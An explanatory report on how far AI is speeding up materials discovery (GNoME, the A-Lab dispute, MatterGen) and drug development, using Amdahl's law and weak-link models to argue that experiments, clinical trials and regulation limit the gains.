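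Upcoming trial results will provide better evidence. Generate Biomedicines used AI to improve an antibody for severe asthma, and expects the main results of its two Phase III trials in late 2028 or early 2029. But doctors already prescribe another antibody against the same target, so those trials will mostly test how well AI can refine a molecule. The rentosertib trial, with results due in October 2029, will test whether AI can find the right target.

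## Has AI shortened the path to new materials?

AI can now propose new crystals far faster than chemists can make them. But many of the proposed crystals have turned out to be unrealistic or already known, and proposing a crystal is only the first step toward a product.

### From a calculation to a product

Most of this research concerns inorganic crystals, in which atoms of a few elements repeat in a regular pattern. Batteries, magnets and computer chips depend on them. Researchers usually start by calculating whether a proposed crystal would be stable or break down into other compounds.

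Suppose the only known compound of elements X and Y is XY, and forming it lowers the atoms' energy by 100 millielectronvolts per atom. Someone then proposes X₃Y. The same four atoms could instead form one unit of XY with two atoms of X left over, which would lower their energy by an average of 50 per atom. If forming X₃Y lowers the energy by 60 per atom, the compound is stable by a margin of 10. If forming it lowers the energy by only 40, X₃Y will tend to break down into XY and X. On a graph of energy against composition, X₃Y has to lie below the line that joins X to XY to be stable. Chemists call that line, extended across all the known compounds, the convex hull.

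Researchers calculate the energies with density functional theory, which approximates how electrons behave in a solid. A compound that passes must still go through four more steps.

| Step | What computation can do | What remains physical |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Most of the work, with errors | Nothing until the next step |
| Synthesis | Suggest ingredients and temperatures | Mixing, heating, identifying the result |
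| Properties | Estimate some, such as stiffness | Measuring a real sample |
| Manufacture | Simulate parts of the process | Building and running a plant |
| Certification | Plan tests and analyze the data | Running the tests, sometimes for years |

### Google DeepMind's 381,000 crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published a very large set of predictions about which crystals are stable, from a system called GNoME. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe how a program generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated the candidates' energies and filtered out most of them. The researchers then calculated the energies of the rest more accurately with density functional theory and used the results to train the network for the next round. At first, fewer than 6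 percent of the crystals the network picked proved stable in these calculations. After six rounds, more than 80 percent did.

GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that looked stable compared with those already in databases. When the new crystals were also compared with each other, 381,000 remained on the new convex hull, meaning they still looked stable. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals. Google called the result "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

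The loop resembles an AI proving theorems with Lean, except that this checker can be wrong. When the team repeated the calculation with a more accurate version of the theory, 84 percent of the two- and three-element crystals still looked stable. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, so some of the predictions were right. But those are only about 0.2 percent of the 381,000, and nobody had tried to make most of the others, so we can't tell from the 736 what share of the rest are real.

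Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists from the University of California, Santa Barbara, went through part of the list by hand. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, realistic and useful all at once. About 11 percent of the entries contained strongly radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram. They picked ten entries at random and found a closely related known structure for each.

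Their most serious objection concerns disorder. One GNoME prediction combines rhodium with dysprosium and holmium, neighboring metals in the periodic table that behave almost identically. The calculation gives dysprosium and holmium separate sets of positions in the crystal. In a furnace, the two would almost certainly mix at random, and the result would be a variation on a known family of compounds. The calculation doesn't account for this mixing because it applies at absolute zero, where the arrangement with the lowest energy is the most stable. Heat favors random mixing because there are vastly more random arrangements than ordered ones.

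Google DeepMind told 404 Media, for its article *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by all its claims. It said that laboratories had already made hundreds of the crystals, and that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the crystals look familiar, but it doesn't address disorder.

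Cheetham and Seshadri did welcome a longer list of candidates, because they think most breakthroughs come from exploring compounds that chemists already have. For example, chemists first made magnesium diboride in the 1950s, but nobody noticed until 2001 that it is a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when cold enough. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, told 404 Media that scientists know the properties of only a fraction of the 50,000 or so inorganic crystals already made. She thinks predicting those properties might be more useful than predicting millions of new compounds.

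### The A-Lab dispute

On the same day as the GNoME paper, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), which describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making predicted compounds. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and took an X-ray pattern, whose peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged. Other software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target compound. If less than half of the sample was the target, the system tried a different recipe.

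The A-Lab team originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, and 43 with some human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. They judged that about two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the compounds the A-Lab was trying to make. They also found that the software had fitted many of the X-ray patterns badly, or had failed to identify a mixture of known compounds that explained them better.

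The Berkeley team replied in January 2026 with *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), saying they had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, declared four results inconclusive and reduced the count to 36 of 57. Some later work repeats the old figure, including the review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*.

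The Berkeley team conceded the point about novelty but mostly maintained that the A-Lab had made what it set out to make. The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. The team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different compound. By either standard, the A-Lab showed that robots can run this kind of chemistry for weeks, which is an achievement, but a much smaller one than discovering 41 materials.

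Even at the A-Lab's pace, it would take one such laboratory more than 300 years to attempt all of GNoME's stable crystals.

### A stricter test

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida tested how often the databases are right (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026). They chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and, in some cases, kept the product at 1,000°C for a week.

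Eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal with the intended composition. Three of those were already in the older literature, although one database still listed one of them as theoretical. Three were new, and two were borderline. Of the 26 failures, eleven separated into several other compounds, ten came out as disordered versions of the target, one formed a different random mixture, and four produced something the team couldn't identify. Three of the ten disordered ones might be ordered, since some neighboring elements are barely distinguishable by X-ray.

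The researchers then looked for a way to predict the failures. Eleven of the targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, a calculated energy below the convex hull and no vibrations that would make the crystal collapse. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team found this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new compounds.

Success rates elsewhere have varied widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds and another that made none of 15. The successful group stayed within a single, well-understood chemical family and chose compounds with a large calculated margin of stability. Choosing targets carefully seems to matter more than having many of them.

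### Designing a material to order

People have to look for uses for the crystals that GNoME proposes. MatterGen, a generative model that Microsoft researchers published in *Nature* in 2025, is designed to generate crystals with a property the user specifies. It starts with randomly arranged atoms and repeatedly adjusts the elements, their positions and the size of the repeating unit until they form a plausible crystal, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture.

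The MatterGen team reported making and measuring one of MatterGen's designs, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. They had specified a resistance to compression, and the sample came within 20 percent of it. But the crystal was disordered, and Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists first made that form in 1971. One sample is also almost no evidence of how often the method works. Still, a program that picks out a forgotten compound with the right stiffness could be quite useful.

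General language models can also search for materials now. The company Discovered Materials asked seven of them to look for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers need to keep stacked chips cool. On its *Material Discovery Bench*, the models averaged 1.3 to 4.0 candidates per run that passed the calculations. Only one candidate, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible recipe. The company is trying to make the candidates in its laboratory.

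Machine learning has produced some real discoveries. In June 2026, Aalto University announced two new superconductors that physicists had found with the help of machine learning (*Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more*, 2026). Known superconductors need either intense cold or enormous pressure, so a new one isn't necessarily useful.

### The study that MIT disowned

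For a while there seemed to be excellent evidence that AI speeds up materials research inside companies. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics student at MIT, posted a paper about an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams using an AI tool produced 44 percent more new materials and 17 percent more product innovations, and filed 39 percent more patents. Journalists and other researchers quoted these figures widely.

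In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, had raised concerns about it and said that nobody should rely on its findings. The preprint server arXiv removed the paper, according to The Atlantic.

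The figures still circulate, but they shouldn't count as evidence. MIT's decision leaves the question of whether AI helps companies as open as it was before the paper appeared.

### What robotic laboratories are good at

Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out, have done best at improving things that people already know how to make. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a system that ran 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny glowing crystals whose color depends on their makeup. It searched for the recipes that gave the brightest and purest light at six chosen colors, then made batches 30 times as large. Another system adjusted ten manufacturing settings for perovskite solar cells and reached efficiencies above 23 percent.

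These tasks gave the software a number to improve and an answer within hours, much like AlphaEvolve's work on Google's software. Making a new solid compound is slower. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) gives the timings for a newer version of the A-Lab, which handles materials that air would ruin, including possible battery materials. For each sample, weighing takes about 19 minutes, mixing 20, and grinding and X-ray preparation 37. Heating takes 21 hours on average. Even if robots did the other steps instantly, each sample would take only about 6 percent less time. Two furnaces that hold six samples each help a good deal, and more furnaces would help further, but they don't shorten the heating time for each sample.

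The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that people also have to look after the equipment.

Investors are betting that bigger laboratories of this kind will pay off. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-wrote both the GNoME and the A-Lab papers, and the company started with $300 million. *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, says in its headline that AI should go to the laboratory after mathematics. Cubuk's experience should be valuable, since he has seen how predictions hold up when chemists examine them. But the company will have to show that its materials are new and that there is demand for them.

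### From the laboratory to the market

On September 13, 2026, five days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, scientists at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in China discussed whether other fields would soon have a similar breakthrough (季, 2026, *当数学堡垒被攻克，其他学科能否迎来AI突破时刻？*). Qian Cheng, a materials researcher at Suzhou Laboratory, said that getting from a theoretical design to industrial production often takes decades. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is more than 20 years old and still faces many obstacles to mature use. Qian thought that cutting this time to three to five years might be more of a real breakthrough for AI in materials than predicting a new superconductor.

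Some materials have reached the market within a few years without AI. Masato Sagawa developed neodymium magnets in Japan in 1982, and his company was selling them within about three years. They were stronger than existing magnets, and factories could make them with familiar powder methods. Lithium cobalt oxide took eleven years to get from a 1980 paper to Sony's first lithium-ion battery, partly because the rest of the battery didn't exist yet. General Electric began working on heat-resistant ceramic composites for jet engines in the 1980s, and airliners first flew with them in 2016. Because a failure could kill people, an engine maker has to know how a part will behave after thousands of flights.

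Computers helped design commercial materials before the current AI boom. The American company QuesTek used calculations of how alloys behave at different temperatures to design Ferrium S53, a corrosion-resistant steel for aircraft landing gear. The designers knew from the start what the steel was for, and it went from design to first flight in roughly ten years, which is fast for a safety-critical aircraft part.

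GNoME's crystals have no such history yet. When DeepMind answered its critics, it pointed to compounds that laboratories had made and didn't name a product. The predictions were three years old in November 2026, so even an excellent material among them would probably still be in development.

### Has pure mathematics helped?

None of these AI systems needed a new theorem. GNoME learned from calculated energies, and the A-Lab's software learned from published recipes.

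Recent pure mathematics has come closest to contributing through work on how to tell whether two crystals are the same. Databases describe a crystal by a small box of atoms that repeats in every direction. For a row of atoms spaced exactly one unit apart, the repeating box is one unit long and holds one atom. If every second atom moves by a thousandth of a unit, the smallest repeating box becomes two units long and holds two atoms. A program that compares boxes will classify the two crystals as very different, even though comparing the distances between neighboring atoms would show that almost nothing has changed.

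Reliably comparing all crystals is much harder. Kurlin writes in *Duplicate dilemma* that the problem had been open since at least 1964 and that mathematicians resolved it in 2022. A July 2026 talk, *Data Science exposed thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases*, discusses the results for several databases, including GNoME's. This mathematics shortens the list of candidates so that chemists don't investigate the same crystal twice, but it doesn't add new candidates.

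An older theorem has been far more important. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest possible energy of a material's electrons depends only on their density at each point. A full description of 100 electrons needs 300 coordinates, while their density needs only three. The proof led to density functional theory, but it shows only that an exact formula for the energy exists, not what the formula is, so every calculation uses an approximation. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that no efficient method can calculate the exact formula in general, unless some problems that seem too hard even for quantum computers turn out to be easy. An AI mathematician is therefore unlikely to find an exact formula, though it might well find a better approximation.

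Better calculations would have helped the A-Lab only slightly. Of the 17 targets it failed to make, 13 failed for experimental reasons, most often because the ingredients reacted too slowly. The team then made two of them by grinding the samples again and heating them to higher temperatures, which raised the success rate to 67 percent. Calculation errors accounted for only three failures. Fixing those errors would have raised the rate to 70 percent, but only by removing three compounds that should not have been on the target list.

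The Florida experiment is more encouraging because its stricter standard counts disorder as a failure. It also showed that the databases often contradict each other. Fourteen of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database are stable according to one and unstable according to another. For two compounds, the calculated margins differ by about 100 millielectronvolts per atom, ten times the margin that made X₃Y stable in the earlier example.

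A full prediction would include heat and random mixing, as QuesTek's calculations did for its steel. Scientists know how to do this, but doing it for a whole database takes too much work and computing. OpenAI's new method for multiplying matrices is too impractical to help, but AI agents that run simulations might. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a system that runs complex simulations from start to finish, so scientists who aren't specialists can use them. If such tools can screen out unstable and disordered compounds as well as the Florida group's rule did, chemists could get the same eight crystals from 11 attempts instead of 34.

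## How much faster can the whole path become if reasoning costs almost nothing?

In the newer version of Berkeley's robotic laboratory, a sample spends so long in the furnace that doing every other step instantly would save only about 6 percent of the time. Computer designers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, argued that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, so the other parts soon take up most of the running time. The usual formula is:

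S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes.

### A drug that takes twelve years

Suppose a company spends five years discovering a drug and seven on trials and regulatory review, and AI then makes discovery ten times as fast. In the formula, p is 5/12 and s is 10, so S is 1.6, and the drug takes 7.5 years instead of 12. If discovery took no time at all, S would rise only to 1.7, and the drug would still take seven years, six months less than with the tenfold speedup.

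Trials now often take longer than in this example. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median time in clinical development at 10 years in 2025. If discovery takes five years before that, a tenfold speedup in discovery would cut the total from 15 years to 10.5, and even instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Other estimates of trial length are seven or eight years, depending on which drugs they count, but discovery is the shorter part in all of them.

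Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. In drug development that amount could fall, because most of the work goes into drugs that fail.

### Fewer failures

Suppose a drug has a 0.5 chance of passing Phase I, 0.3 of passing Phase II, 0.6 of passing Phase III and 0.9 of then winning approval. Its overall chance of approval is therefore 0.081, so about 12 candidates have to enter trials for each one that reaches patients. Doubling the Phase II chance to 0.6 would reduce that number to about six.

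| Stage | Chance of passing | Candidates entering per approval | The same, if the Phase II chance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 0.5 | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| Phase II | 0.3 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Phase III | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Review | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The published rates are similar. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* describes a study of 9,704 drug programs with success rates of 52, 29, 58 and 91 percent, which imply about 13 candidates per approval. Large companies may do better. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) give 10 percent as the usual benchmark for getting from Phase I to approval, but calculate an average of about 14 percent for 18 leading companies, or about seven candidates per approval.

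A higher Phase II success rate saves a lot of money, but it doesn't make any single drug arrive sooner. It also leaves the number of Phase III trials per approval unchanged. If the rate doubled and companies kept starting as many drugs as before, they would get twice as many approvals but would need twice as many Phase III trials, and proportionately more patients and hospitals.

Finding more drug candidates without improving their chances of success has achieved little so far. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* (2026) reports that the number of candidates has roughly doubled in a decade, while American approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. Formation Bio develops drugs that others discover, so it has an interest in saying that discovery is the easy part, but its figures fit the arithmetic.

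### When the weakest link sets the pace

Economists use a more general version of Amdahl's law, called a weak-link model. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that one such model, the O-ring model, is named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle was lost even though nearly all its other parts worked.

Benjamin Jones, who helped measure the citation distance between papers and patents, applies this idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). For a short list of tasks, his formula comes down to:

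R = (w₁r₁^θ + w₂r₂^θ + … + wₙrₙ^θ)^(1/θ)

R is the rate of progress, each r is the output of one task, and the weights w add up to one. The number θ (theta) describes how well extra output from one task can make up for a shortage in another. When θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, so a large enough surplus in one task can make up for any shortage. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, which means that progress stops if any one task produces nothing.

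Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, reasoning and experiments, each with an output of 1, and AI raises reasoning to 100. The ordinary average of the two outputs would be 50.5. With θ at −1, the formula instead gives their harmonic mean, so R is only 1.98, and infinite reasoning would raise it only to 2. Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts in the same way.

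Jones also allows researchers to move their budget between tasks. About a third of research spending goes to things other than labor. If AI made that third infinitely productive, and θ were −1, research would become 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give a factor of 1.5, and researchers would gain another factor of 1.5 by spending the money they saved on the remaining tasks. But that third includes buildings, telescopes and electricity. If AI made only half of it infinitely productive, the speedup would fall to 1.44.

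That would still matter a great deal. In Jones's example, raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

To speed up research much more than that, machines have to take over work that people do now. Even infinitely capable machines would make research only four times as fast if they took over a quarter of the human tasks, about ten times as fast if they took over half, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90 percent. Jones therefore thinks that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He expects a superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics enormously but drug development perhaps only modestly, because so much of drug development consists of experiments.

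These figures depend heavily on θ. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of fields and got about −1 for the typical field. But they compared teams of people, and θ could be different for a team made up mostly of machines.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a similar formula to the whole economy. They assume that a machine can fully replace a person within any one task, but that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. They use an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ = 1/(1 − θ), of 0.3. This corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, which is a tighter bottleneck than in Benjamin Jones's examples.

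Their evidence includes what happened to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other things businesses spend money on, that share should have risen.

In the paper's model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues much as it has since 1950. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. The paper is a draft, and its numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts much faster growth than the model allows, because the blogger thinks automation will happen earlier.

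People can accept the formula and still disagree about the future if they differ on how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. AlphaFold, for example, let many biologists skip laboratory measurements of protein shapes, though it didn't make the measurements themselves any faster. It is much harder to say whether AI can let doctors skip part of a clinical trial.

### How much can intelligence do for biology?

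Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he expects very capable AI to be limited in the same way by shortages of other things, including data and time for experiments. He also expects it to be constrained by systems too chaotic to predict, laws and customs, and the limits of physics.

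Even so, Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He also argues that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that millions of AI biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

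CRISPR only partly supports his argument. In 1987, biologists noticed an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. To recognize it as a defense against viruses, they needed DNA sequences from many viruses and bacteria, most of which other scientists collected over the next two decades. They then needed experiments to find out how the defense worked. Scientists turned CRISPR into an editing tool in 2012. A smarter reader could have saved some of those 25 years, but probably not most of them. A medicine based on the tool then took another 11 years to win approval.

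Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics support this, since a larger effect takes fewer patients to detect. If half of all patients recover without treatment, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to show reliably that a drug raises this to 55 percent, but only about 40 in each group if the drug raises it to 80 percent. Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which won approval in nine months, and thinks about a year per drug is realistic, with a great many drugs in trials at once.

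The vaccines had unusual advantages, though. COVID-19 was so common that Pfizer's trial of more than 40,000 people recorded 170 cases within months, 162 of them in the placebo group. Governments had also ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug can't show within a few months that the drug slows decline if untreated patients barely change in that time. Checking for rare harms also takes many patients, however well a drug works. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial has to give the drug to about 3,000 people.

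### Are rules the real obstacle?

In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues that trials and regulation will hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. By her figures, trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Trials also produce data on human patients, which better AI models will need and can't get any other way.

One of Teslo's examples is KJ, a baby born with a rare genetic disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In 2025 doctors treated him with a gene-editing therapy that scientists had designed for his mutation in about six months. Teslo writes that the scientists know all they need to help the next child, but can't easily do so because manufacturing costs too much, partly due to regulatory requirements. She also mentions Adaptimmune, a company that brought two cancer therapies to market and then struggled to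 survive because developing them had cost so much.

Over dinner, Teslo used housing to make her case to an employee of an AI company. Builders have known for decades how to build better homes, she said, yet housing is more expensive than ever because building it depends on political will. He answered that AI would soon be extremely persuasive, which seemed to mean that political obstacles wouldn't matter, but Teslo was not convinced.

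Her examples show that intelligence is sometimes not enough, but not that it would contribute little. One objection to her use of Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs per research dollar, is that much of the cost of trials comes from testing drugs that don't work. If better reasoning led to better targets, trials would cost less per approved drug even under the same regulations.

Teslo and Amodei agree that the trial system is slower than it needs to be. Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways around such obstacles, perhaps by helping to improve the system. Teslo thinks people have to start changing the rules now.

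Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. They criticize both those who think a superintelligence will remove every obstacle and those who point to clinical trials as if that settled the question. For them, finding the bottleneck is only the "starting point", and the next step is to ask whether drug testing could be faster, for instance by testing some things in computer simulations. This is the most useful approach, but their essay announces a new research organization and leaves the answers for later.

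### Which waits could shrink?

Some waits come from biology, and others from rules or money.

| Wait | What mostly sets it | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing whether a disease gets worse | Biology | A sign of benefit that appears sooner |
| Side effects that appear late | Biology | Better warning tests, to some extent |
| Finding patients | Money, rules and how rare the disease is | More hospitals, simpler entry criteria |
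| Gaps between trials | Money and company decisions | Earlier funding, overlapping phases |
| Regulatory review | Rules and staffing | Reading data as they arrive |
| Research grants | Money and institutions | Quicker decisions |

The Phase III trial of rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, for example, is expected to take about 37 months from the first patient's first dose to the main results. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for only 12 of those months. Most of the remaining time presumably goes to finding patients, about seven at each center. With twice as many centers, Insilico might find them in half the time, but it would have to pay for the extra centers and train their staff. Some of the difficulty in finding patients is also biological, because the disease is uncommon.

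Recruitment is slow across the industry. The median time to enroll patients rose to more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between one trial and the next, when nobody is waiting for a patient to respond to treatment, grew by three months. A year earlier, the institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* called enrollment the largest opportunity to shorten trials.

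AI could search medical records for suitable patients, draft protocols and prepare a company's next trial while the current one is still running. Some investors doubt that AI will help much. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects it to help with statistics and medical writing but not with "the big stuff", such as negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients there.

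At universities, getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months, according to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. An AI can write the application in an afternoon, but if every applicant uses one, the only result will be more for reviewers to read.

### Better experiments and robotic laboratories

Before trials begin, better reasoning could save time by reducing the number of experiments. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with three weeks of experiments and one week of analysis and planning, for a total of 40 weeks. If AI does the analysis and planning instantly, the project still takes 30 weeks. If the AI also chooses experiments so well that four rounds are enough, the project takes 12 weeks, even though each round of experiments still takes three.

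Some evidence suggests that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed. Claude's success rate on the protein target RBX1 was about eight times the earlier competition's, so a laboratory could make far fewer proteins and get the same number of successes. But Claude had read the competition's results, so some of the improvement came from experiments other people had already done.

Robots can also help by running many experiments at once and working through the night. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, left to found Discovery Loop with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. According to Pouladian (2026), in *The Next Inflection Is the Lab*, the company aims to automate complicated experiments from start to finish, in fields from computer hardware to drug discovery and clean energy. Google has invested in Discovery Loop and is supplying the company's computing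 for its first year.

Discovery Loop is only four months old, so the idea behind it is easier to judge than the company. Robots shorten the gaps between steps and let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't make cells grow faster. Many human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so an experiment that follows them through ten divisions takes about ten days whether people or robots run it.

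Pouladian also describes Terray Therapeutics, a company he has invested in. The company says its Los Angeles laboratory makes about a billion measurements of molecules every quarter, though people still load the trays. These measurements could be very valuable for training AI, as long as they predict what happens in patients.

Another of his examples shows why laboratories will still have plenty to do. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Designing whole genomes that work is a remarkable achievement, but the researchers had to build and test 285 designs to find the 16 that worked.

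### Earlier signs of benefit

The most direct way to shorten a clinical trial is to find a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that changes early and predicts whether patients will eventually do better. In the 1990s, HIV researchers learned to measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood, so they could see within weeks whether a drug was working instead of waiting to see who became ill or died. In 1996, American regulators approved the HIV drug indinavir 42 days after its maker applied.

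Judging drugs by a bad surrogate for survival can kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A trial then tested whether the drugs saved lives. About ten months in, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

Researchers usually need long trials to validate a surrogate before it can shorten later ones, but sometimes those trials have already been done. In multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, it can take years to see whether a treatment delays the return of the disease. Researchers pooled data from earlier trials and found that patients with no detectable cancer cells after about a year tended to do better later. In April 2024, a panel of FDA advisers voted 12 to 0 in favor of using this measure to support early approvals.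 AI could look for similar measures in the records of thousands of finished trials, if companies agreed to share them. This may be one of the best uses of abundant reasoning in medicine, because the years of patient follow-up are already complete.

In the most ambitious version of this idea, AI would replace trials by predicting whether a drug will work. Formation Bio expects AI to get good at designing molecules first, then at predicting whether they are toxic, and last at predicting whether they help patients. Regulators would need evidence before trusting even a nearly perfect model, perhaps correct predictions of five, ten or twenty trials. A good record with cancer drugs wouldn't prove much about the model's predictions for drugs that act on the brain.

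The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a company's AI chooses drugs well. If about 30 percent of drugs normally pass Phase II, a company needs at least six successes in ten trials for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Each trial may take two to four years. A rich company could run all ten at once, but a small one may run out of money before it finishes them.

### What regulators are trying

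The FDA has begun to experiment with faster reviews. In June 2025 it announced a voucher for drugs that it considers national priorities, which it aims to review in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Saving ten months on a drug that takes 12 years shortens the whole path by only about 7 percent.

Two other American changes might save more time, at least for some treatments. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace much of the animal testing of antibody drugs with computer models and human cells. In November 2025 its leaders described a new route for treatments like baby KJ's. If a company succeeds with several patients in a row, each treated with a version made for that patient's mutation, the FDA could approve the general method instead of requiring a separate trial of every version. A large trial is impossible when only one child has the mutation, so for these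 patients the new route matters more than any time saved.

Regulators are also deciding how to deal with AI itself. The FDA has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and Japan's drug regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer, according to IQVIA.

China may offer the best evidence that rules matter. Since 2018, a company there has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and in 2025 the regulator cut this to 30 for some innovative drugs. Doctors can also start certain small early studies with their hospital's approval. Teslo reports that Chinese companies now account for more than half of the deals in which large Western drugmakers license a new drug, up from none a decade ago. China also had cheaper labor, a lot of investment and many scientists returning from abroad, so faster trials aren't the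 only cause. But the increase came well before AI could have caused it.

### Adding up the savings

Suppose quicker recruitment, shorter gaps and an earlier sign of benefit cut trials and review in the original example from seven years to three. That would be a large improvement, but for many diseases nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

| Change | Total years | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1.0 |
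| Discovery ten times faster | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Instant discovery | 7 | 1.7 |
| Trials and review in three years | 8 | 1.5 |
| Discovery ten times faster, and trials and review in three years | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Instant discovery, and trials and review in three years | 3 | 4.0 |

Faster drug discovery with AI and shorter trials make each other more valuable, because each then saves a larger share of the remaining time. Cutting trials to three years shortens the whole path by a third if discovery is slow, but by more than half if discovery is instant.

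A fourfold speedup is well short of fitting a century of progress into a decade. Researchers who took 12 years over each drug, and started the next only after learning from the last, could make about eight attempts in 100 years. At three years per attempt, those eight would take 24 years. They would fit into a decade only if each took about a year, as Amodei hopes, or if better reasoning made some of them unnecessary. Running many trials at once helps with different diseases and different ideas, but not when researchers need the result of one trial to design the next. Alzheimer's disease may be such a case, and even a three-year attempt at treating it would require first finding an early sign of benefit that regulators trust.

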